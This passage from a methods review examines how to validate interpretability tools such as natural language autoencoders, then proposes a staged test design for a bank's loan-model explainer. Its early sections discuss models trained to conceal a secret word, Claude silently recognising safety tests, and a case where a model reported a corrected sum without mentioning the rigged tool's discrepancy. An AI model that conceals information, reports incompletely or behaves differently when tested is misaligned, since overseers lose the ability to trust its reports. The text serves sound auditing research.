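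In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) add some evidence from other planted behaviours. They applied NLAs to the activation differences between the original models and versions trained to conceal a secret word, and recovered the word in most cases.

### The dispute over ground truth

In May 2026, critics of NLAs cited an outside test on a task with a known answer and called the result negative. Defenders replied that model organisms supply ground truth. The full write-up of the test, Hu and Greenblatt's *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* (2026), reaches a more mixed conclusion: "possibly, but definitely not reliably".

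Hu and Greenblatt gave open models about 900 competition maths problems and made them answer immediately, without written working. They applied published NLAs to the last activation before the answer. Gemma 3 27B solved 45 of the 123 easiest problems. The explanation mentioned the model's answer for 84% of these 45 and singled it out for 42%. For the 78 problems Gemma got wrong, the figures were 47% and zero. About 16% of explanations before correct answers resembled a chain of reasoning, compared with one of the 78 before wrong answers.

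Two controls suggest caution even about the successes. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw only the problems and invented explanations in the NLA's style. The best of ten invented explanations typically rebuilt the activation as well as the real one did, so the NLA's reasoning could be a guess based on the problem. In the second, the researchers edited mistakes out of explanations and steered Gemma with the difference. This corrected the answer in one striking case, but across 65 promising problems, edits from a different problem corrected almost as many answers (10) as the problem's own edits (11).

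This test provides the solution to the problem but not the calculation inside Gemma. If Gemma produced a solution by guessing or from memory, even a perfect NLA would have no steps to report. Neither missing steps nor fluent ones therefore prove whether the NLA succeeded.

The defenders are right that model organisms come closer to providing known answers, at least about whether a tool can find a planted behaviour. But model organisms do not reveal the internal steps either, and a tool's score can depend heavily on how the behaviour was planted. Neither side's evidence can show whether an NLA describes reasoning correctly. Testers could check this with a network whose intermediate steps they had fixed, as in *InterpBench*.

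### Audits of Claude

The correct explanations weren't known for the released Claude models, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the explanations with other evidence. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English message. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the message mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected faulty training data and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. These examples are strong corroboration because they exist independently of any reading of the activations.

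In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph, which estimates how SAE features influence an output, also showed features for "ends in 91" active before the tool call. That method is separate from the NLA, but there is no known correct answer to check it against either.

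*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) checked whether NLAs had been necessary in four of the published case studies, including these two. The researchers described each behaviour to Claude Opus without giving its cause, and Opus could guess the cause every time. An auditor might therefore have reached the same hypotheses without an NLA, but might not have known which to pursue.

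In the largest audit, researchers tested whether Claude represents a safety test as a test without mentioning it. They applied the NLA to 50 random tokens in each response and flagged the response if any explanation referred to an evaluation. Anthropic reports flag rates of 26% on a coding benchmark, 16% on a test of destructive actions, and under 1% in ordinary use. Seven of the 16 evaluations had flag rates above 5% although the model never mentioned being tested.

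Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then made changes that should raise or lower the rate. Adding a direction associated with being tested raised it on all six evaluations, and subtracting the direction lowered it. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations. The steering result shows that the NLA responds to that direction in the activations. The rewriting result is weaker evidence, because an NLA that only recognised exam-style wording would show the same pattern. On a blackmail scenario, the NLA flagged fewer responses than the model's own words did, so the rates are better for comparing evaluations than for estimating how often Claude detects a test.

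### From planted behaviours to natural ones

The main experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the original NLA paper, tests whether results from model organisms extend to ordinary models. They searched for odd behaviours that nobody had planted and edited the prompts to find the causes. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a function that generates random numbers in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model misdescribed it in one of 30.

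Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. In one condition it saw only the conversation, and in the others it could also use an NLA, an SAE or an activation oracle. None of the tools improved its predictions on either of two open models. The NLA's explanations usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

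Karvonen and colleagues suggest a reason why success on planted behaviours did not carry over to natural ones. A planted motive tends to appear in the activations as something unrelated to the conversation, such as reward models when the topic is a recipe, so an auditor can spot it. The cause of a natural behaviour is often already in the prompt. If the bank's model rejects applicants because of their postcode, an NLA that outputs "postcode" shows only that the model has read the form, not that the postcode affected the decision.

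This experiment covers behaviours that an edit to the prompt can explain. It does not show that NLAs would miss a hidden motive that arose by itself, which might look as foreign as a planted one. Like the studies by Dingeto, Denamganaï, and Hu and Greenblatt, it also used open models. These negative results and the success on the altered Haiku therefore do not establish how reliable the NLA for Opus 4.6 is. The steering experiments connect a few of that NLA's explanations to Claude's outputs, and the faulty training data confirm one hypothesis. No test has measured how often the NLA's claims about Claude's unspoken reasoning are true.

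## How to design a sequence of tests

Most studies of explanation methods cover a single stage, each with its own methods and scores, so readers can rarely track one method's results from a synthetic formula to a real model. A planned sequence of tests would make this possible. Suppose a bank is considering a tool that names the input fields driving its loan model's decisions. The bank can use the same tests whether the tool uses gradients, alters the loan application, or has a language model read the loan model's activations.

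### Fix the question and the form of the answer

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers tend to work in the wrong order, developing methods before deciding what an explanation should achieve and how to check it. They used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. It labeled 77% as proposing a new method and only 11% as formally defining what an explanation should achieve. The accompanying survey found a similar pattern among practitioners, of whom 52.9% chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29.4% because rigorous research supported it.

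For the loan tool, the tester needs a question that means the same thing at every stage, such as "Which fields can change this model's decision?" The tool answers with a list of fields, and a field belongs on the list if changing it alone alters the decision for at least one realistic applicant. When the model is a formula, the tester can read the correct list from the formula. When it is a trained network, the tester changes fields in many applications, especially those near the training rule's thresholds, and records which changes alter the decision. If the network has learned to use the postcode, the postcode belongs on the correct list even if the training rule doesn't include it.

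On the bank's own model, this definition can show that a field is used but not that it is ignored. If one applicant's decision flips when the postcode changes, the model uses the postcode. But the model might use it in only one district, so even a thousand unchanged decisions would not prove that it ignores the postcode. The tester can therefore check the fields that the tool names but not the ones it leaves out. This is enough to estimate precision on the real model, but the only evidence about recall comes from the stages where the answer is known.

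If the form has ten fields and queries are unlimited, the bank may learn enough by changing the fields itself, without the tool. The tests should therefore resemble cases where the bank would want the tool, such as when forms have hundreds of fields or queries are limited.

### Add one difficulty at a time

The first five targets in the sequence below use the same rule. The model rejects applicants whose debts exceed half their income, unless they have been in their job for more than five years.

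| Target | What is new |
|---|---|
| A formula that applies the rule to ten unrelated fields | Starting point |
| A small network trained on the formula's decisions | Learned weights |
| The same kind of network, trained on applicants whose income and postcode are correlated | Correlated fields |
| A language model fine-tuned on the same applicants, with each application written as a sentence | Model size and type |
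| The same language model with the same planted rule, tested on real applications | Natural data |
| The bank's own model | A rule that nobody planted |

If the tool's score drops between the third and fourth targets, the tester knows that the change of model caused the drop. A tester who went straight from the formula to real applications would have four possible causes to consider. In SMERF, Kim and colleagues could separate the effects of harder rules and busier backgrounds because they introduced one after the other.

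This approach tests each difficulty only in combination with the earlier ones. Correlated fields might do no harm in a small network but serious harm in a language model, and the tester would then attribute the harm to the language model alone. Testing every combination of four difficulties would take 16 targets instead of five, and some of those targets cannot exist, such as real applications with uncorrelated fields. A reasonable compromise is to add one or two targets that combine difficulties the tester thinks are likely to interact.

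### The engineering precedent

Engineers who simulate air flow organise their tests in a similar way. Oberkampf and Trucano (2002), in *Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics*, describe a hierarchy of four tiers and apply it to a hypersonic cruise missile:

- **Complete system.** The missile itself, under realistic conditions.
- **Subsystem cases.** Real parts of it, such as the heat-resistant coating together with the metal skin underneath.
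- **Benchmark cases.** Simplified hardware made for the test, for instance to study hypersonic flow over a surface that gradually burns away.
- **Unit problems.** One physical process at a time, such as smooth hypersonic flow over a simple shape.

Each tier is one level less complex than the tier above. Engineers design the hierarchy from the top down so that every test is relevant to the missile, and they need a different hierarchy for a crash than for normal flight. A bank should likewise start from its own model and identify what makes it hard to explain, instead of collecting whatever benchmarks are available.

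Oberkampf and Trucano point out that the approach relies on "linear-system thinking", which assumes that confidence in the parts adds up to confidence in the whole. The approach becomes less useful when moving up a tier introduces strong interactions. Oberkampf and Trucano also warn against assuming that a simulation that predicts one quantity accurately will do the same for another. A simulation may need 100 to 1,000 times as many grid points to predict the heating of a wing's surface as accurately as the force on the wing. Similarly, a tool that identifies the right fields may still be wrong about the thresholds at which they matter.

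Engineers do not fully understand some physics, such as turbulence, so the NPARC Alliance, whose guidance is on a NASA website, suggests running the simulation with several turbulence models and comparing the results. Similarly, if a tester is unsure what should replace a field that the tool removes, they can try several replacement values and compare the results.

The comparison with engineering fails at the top of the hierarchy. Engineers can put sensors on a missile and compare the measured temperatures with the predicted ones. Such data are scarce and often poor, and some tests, such as destroying a full-size nuclear containment building, are not feasible. But when engineers can take a measurement, they measure the quantity they predicted. The bank can query its model a million times and record every activation, but none of these readings is the correct explanation.

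### Baselines and a negative control

At each stage, the tester also needs a random baseline, which names fields by chance, as well as the black-box baseline, to see how well a tool could score even if it didn't work. If the rule uses three of ten fields, naming three at random gives an average F1 of 0.30.

Naming all ten fields is even simpler and scores higher. If three fields are relevant, its precision is 0.3 and its recall is 1, so F1 is 2 × 0.3 × 1 / 1.3 = 0.46. If four are relevant, F1 is 0.57. In Pando, relevance patching scored no higher than 0.57 on rules with four fields, although most of the fields it named were correct. The tester should therefore report precision and recall separately and include naming every field among the baselines.

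A loan model that approves everyone makes a good negative control. No field can change its decisions, so a sound tool should return an empty list. The tester can build this control at every stage, as a formula, a network or a fine-tuned language model, and can also retrain a copy of the bank's model to approve everyone. Tools that always return their top three fields will fail this control, and the bank should know that before it interprets the third field on a list.

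### A score that can be compared across stages

An accuracy of 80% may be impressive at one stage and poor at another. To compare stages, the tester can calculate how much of the available improvement the tool achieves:

comparable score = (method − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline).

A score of 0 means the tool matches the baseline, 1 means it reaches the ceiling, and a negative score means it does worse than the baseline. In Pando, relevance patching averaged 79.7% on models that gave no explanation, compared with 75.0% for the black-box baseline. With a ceiling of 100%, it closes 4.7 / 25.0 = 19% of the gap, a score of 0.19.

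A method's score depends heavily on the baseline. Relevance patching closes only 11% of the gap when the baseline is the program that votes among possible decision trees, which reached 77.1%. On models that explain themselves faithfully, it scores 24% against the ten decisions alone but −13% against asking the model. The tester should use the strongest baseline that the bank could realistically apply.

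The table breaks down the results that Zhong and colleagues report for models without explanations. The "gap closed" columns are calculated from their averages.

| Fields in the rule | Accuracy: baseline → tool | Gap closed | Field F1: baseline → tool | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4 → 96.6 | 39% | 92.5 → 98.6 | 81% |
| 2 | 83.9 → 90.4 | 40% | 75.5 → 90.2 | 60% |
| 3 | 64.5 → 70.9 | 18% | 44.5 → 67.9 | 42% |
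| 4 | 57.2 → 60.8 | 8% | 34.0 → 56.7 | 34% |

Zhong and colleagues observe that the tool's advantage over the baseline in finding the right fields grows with the complexity of the rule, from 6.1 to 22.7 points. The share of the gap that it closes falls from 81% to 34%. The tool adds more on complex rules because the baseline leaves more to find, but the tool also misses more. Publishing only the comparable score would hide one of these trends, so the raw figures should appear beside it.

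The score becomes unstable when the baseline is close to the ceiling. If the baseline for one-field rules had been one point higher or lower, which is well within the margin of error, the 39% would have been 26% or 48%. The score also depends on when the tester takes the average. Averaging the four accuracy scores gives 27%, while calculating one score from the overall averages gives 19%. The tester should choose between these methods before seeing the results.

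### Ceilings below 100%

Predictions can be imperfect even when the explanation is perfect. If a language model gives a borderline applicant a different answer one time in ten, nobody can predict more than 90% of its answers to that application. Zhong and colleagues avoided most of this problem by testing only on cars for which the model followed its planted rule. But a second language model makes the predictions by applying the rule that the agent writes down, and it may make mistakes. A tester can measure the highest achievable accuracy by giving the second model the true rule. If it predicted 97% of decisions correctly with that rule, relevance patching would close 21% of the gap instead of 19%.

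Other modelling fields calculate a noise ceiling for the same reason. Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, presents a small model of how people decide who should receive scarce humanitarian aid, tested on simulated people and households. For outcomes measured with random error, the largest share of variance that any model can explain is

R²_ceiling = 1 − Var(noise) / Var(observed).

If the observed outcomes have a variance of 10 and the noise has a variance of 2, a model can explain at most 80% of the variance, so one that explains 76% has achieved 95% of what is possible.

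Before training, Nowak also checked that a planner that knew the true effects would achieve at least 1.3 times the benefit of dividing the aid money equally. The part of the system that plans how to distribute aid later achieved 99.4% of the fully informed planner's benefit, which would mean little if an equal division worked almost as well. A tester of the loan tool can run the same kind of check by comparing an agent that knows the relevant fields with one that does not. If the two predict new decisions equally well, the target cannot show whether the tool is useful.

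### Try out the substitute measures where the answer is known

On the bank's model, the tester will have to rely on substitute measures. For this tool, these might be how much the model's score drops when the named fields are replaced, how accurately an agent predicts new decisions from the list, and how closely the tool agrees with another method. The tester should also calculate these measures at the stages where the ground truth is known and compare them with the tool's true precision and recall.

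The tester needs answers of varying quality, and can produce them by taking a correct list and replacing one, two or three of its fields with wrong ones. A measure that gives these damaged lists the same score as the correct one will not reveal such mistakes on the bank's model. If the measure works on the formula but fails once income and postcode are correlated, the bank has little reason to use it, because its real applicants' data has correlated fields too.

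The negative controls belong in this comparison too, since they exposed a misleading measure in Chanin's audit of SAEBench.

### Write the key and the pass marks in advance

A tester who knows the answer can favour settings that produce it, as when Jonas and Kording chose the number of signals that made the chip's clock easiest to recognise. One person should plant the rule and keep the answer key, while another runs the tool and submits its lists. They should also agree on pass marks before they start. For example, they might require the tool to close at least half of the gap at every known stage and to return an empty list for 95% of the models that approve everyone.

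*AllotNet* illustrates the value of this procedure and some of its limits. Nobody knows how much weight people give to each criterion when they allocate aid, so Nowak invented a population with known preferences, generated 5.6 million sessions from it and kept those preferences out of the training data. The model passed all 16 checks, but some were easy to pass. One check required the groups of people that the model identified to match the groups built into the population with a score of only 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the model scored 0.67. Another was meant to show that one group of sessions gave better estimates than another, but the model could pass even if those estimates were slightly worse.

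Nowak lowered one threshold after seeing the result. A compressed version of the model was supposed to preserve the ranking of every predicted outcome with a correlation of at least 0.95, but one outcome reached only 0.77, and Nowak lowered its threshold to 0.70. Nowak discloses the change and gives both versions, so readers can judge it. Although the training was blind, Nowak is the only author and presumably knew the key while designing the model.

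Astronomers have organised a stricter test. When a galaxy lies in front of a distant quasar, its gravity splits the quasar's light into several images that reach Earth at different times. Astronomers can use the delays to calculate the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe is expanding. In *Time Delay Lens Modeling Challenge*, Ding, Treu and colleagues (2018) invited other researchers to do this for simulated galaxies. The organisers published the scoring measures before anyone submitted an answer and kept the true value secret from the participating teams.

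*Time Delay Lens Modelling Challenge*, the results paper by Ding, Treu and colleagues (2020), describes three blind levels with 16 systems each. The first used realistic images of the quasar's host galaxy. The second also withheld the telescope's exact blur, and the third took the mass of the nearer galaxy from cosmological simulations. The organisers drew a new Hubble constant for each level, so a team could not reuse its answer from an earlier one. They also produced the images with two programs, in case a team used one of them for its own analysis. At the second level, methods that used all the data met the target of an average error below 2%.

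The third level was the most realistic but the least informative. After revealing the answers, the organisers discovered that the underlying simulations were not precise enough to test methods to within a few per cent, so they could not tell whether an error came from the method or the simulation. The loan sequence has a similar weakness, because the answer key for its most realistic known target is also the hardest to check. The tester should verify this key before running the tool, for instance by confirming that the planted rule still predicts the language model's decisions on real applications.

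Test data can also be unrealistic in ways the organisers did not intend. A team that took part in the challenge reports in *The Hubble constant from eight time-delay galaxy lenses* (2020) that the images in real systems are spread about twice as widely around the galaxy as those in simulated systems. Before running the loan tool, the tester can similarly compare simulated and real applications, for example by checking how often fields are blank and how strongly the fields are correlated.

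### Keep one stage out of development

Developers who can see a benchmark's results will adjust their methods to it, even if they never see the answer key. Oberkampf and Trucano distinguish validation from calibration, which is adjusting a simulation to match the data. To keep the two separate, they recommend that experimenters give the modellers every detail of the test conditions but withhold the measurements until the modellers have submitted their predictions.

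Pando gives a small example of how tuning can affect results. A coding agent tried to improve on relevance patching using only car-buying models that gave no explanation. Its final version of the method gained 2.0 points on those models, 1.4 on the film and safety-policy models, and 0.8 on models with unfaithful explanations. These gains are within the margin of error, but they shrink as one would expect if part of the improvement were specific to car buying. The other models were not fully held out, because the researchers tested on them after each improvement.

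*EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) proposes a shared platform that keeps the test data and answer keys private. Developers download the training data and the trained model, then submit the code of their explanation method in a standard format. The platform runs the code and publishes the scores next to those of existing methods. Developers can't read the answer keys, but they can still tune their methods to the scores if they can submit repeatedly. Limiting submissions, or adding a final test run only once per method, would reduce this problem.

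For the loan tool, the best stage to hold back is the language model that applies a planted rule to real applications, because it is the known target closest to the bank's model. After the developers finish the tool, the tester runs it on this stage once. The stage cannot then provide an independent test of later versions. *TDCOSMO IV (2020)* describes astronomers testing a new method on the lens challenge before applying it to real galaxies. This is useful practice, but a challenge cannot provide another blind test once its answers are published.

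The tester can easily plant a new rule by drawing one at random and fine-tuning the language model again. The tester should also vary the training recipe, because otherwise developers could adapt to one way of planting rules.

### Two methods and three kinds of consistency

Suppose that two tools have the following comparable scores. Both tools and all the figures are invented.

| | Formula | Trained network | Language model with a planted rule | Mean | Minimum |
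|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Method B | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Method A has the higher mean, but Method B has the higher minimum. Method B's score falls by only 0.07 over the three stages, while Method A's falls by 0.55, nearly all of it at the last step. If the bank's model is a language model, Method B is the better choice, because it leads by 0.28 at the most relevant stage and most of Method A's lead in the mean comes from targets the bank will never use. If the bank's model is a small network that reads a table, Method A is the better choice, because the stage where it fails has little to do with that model.

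A straight line through the scores would predict 0.21 for Method A and 0.65 for Method B at a fourth stage. These predictions should not be taken literally, because the stages are not equally far apart and the next difficulty may affect the methods differently from the previous ones. The line shows only that Method A's failure has a cause, which the tester should find before trusting the method on anything larger.

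The difference in means could also be due to chance. If each score has a standard error of 0.05, the difference of 0.04 between the means is about equal to its standard error, while the difference of 0.28 at the last stage is about four times its standard error. The tester should still decide in advance whether to choose by the mean, the minimum or the most relevant stage, since the result in this example depends on that rule.

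Method B seems more consistent, which could mean, among other things, that its score stays the same from stage to stage. The bank needs this if it wants to estimate how many fields the tool has missed. Suppose the tool names five fields on the bank's model and the tester confirms four. If the tool's recall was 0.6 at every known stage and stays there, the model uses about 4 / 0.6 = 6.7 fields, so the tool has probably missed two or three. If its recall ranged from 0.3 to 0.9, the estimate could be anywhere from four to 13 fields.

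A bank that only wants to pick the best tool just needs the order of the methods to stay the same, even if all their scores fall. A stable ranking is weak evidence when there are few methods, because two methods will keep the same order half the time by chance. With five methods, the chance is one in 120. A stable ranking also doesn't show whether the best method is good enough to use.

Two stages can also have the same score for different reasons. For example, a rule might use four fields. On the trained network, the tool names two of them and nothing else, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5. On the language model, it names all four and four irrelevant fields, so its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1. F1 is 0.67 in both cases. A bank that wants to know whether its model uses postcode could trust a "yes" from the tool in the first case and a "no" in the second. If the bank doesn't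 know which case its model resembles, it can trust neither answer. For an auditor, a tool that always makes the same kind of mistake may be more useful than one with a higher but less predictable score.

### What to spend on each stage

Tests on formulas take almost no effort, so a tester can run thousands of them. But once a method has passed a few, passing more tests on similar formulas adds little evidence, as the calculation with Bayes' rule showed. Most of the effort should go to the later stages, where each target takes more work and the results are more relevant.

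Testing on fewer models makes the results less precise. Zhong and colleagues averaged over 240 models for each type of explanation, which gave relevance patching a margin of error of 2.1 points. With 20 equally varied models, the margin would be between seven and eight points, larger than the method's 4.7-point advantage over the baseline. They ran both methods on the same models and cars, which makes the comparison more precise than these margins suggest, but this cannot make up for having only a few models. Their automated search for a better agent cost about 600 dollars, and they left one of the three scenarios out of some additional comparisons to save money.

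Methods that require a lot of expert labour or computing time may never get a proper test. The organisers of the lens challenge chose 48 systems as a compromise between statistical power and effort. The most careful published analyses took an expert about a year per system and up to a million hours of computing time, so the challenge could test only faster methods. Laborious circuit analysis of a language model has the same problem, and success with a quick, automated version may not apply to the careful one.

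When the budget does not cover the whole sequence, the tester has to decide which difficulties to leave out. Oberkampf and Trucano recommend a procedure from nuclear reactor safety in which experts list the physical processes and rank them by importance to the system. For the loan tool, the tester would list the ways the bank's model differs from the available targets. Correlated fields would probably be near the top, since they can change what a correct answer is, and they cost little to add to a small network. Model size is more expensive to test, but a bank that uses a language model cannot leave it out. The bank could save money by skipping the network with uncorrelated fields, but then the tester would not know whether a drop in the score came from the learned weights or from the correlation.
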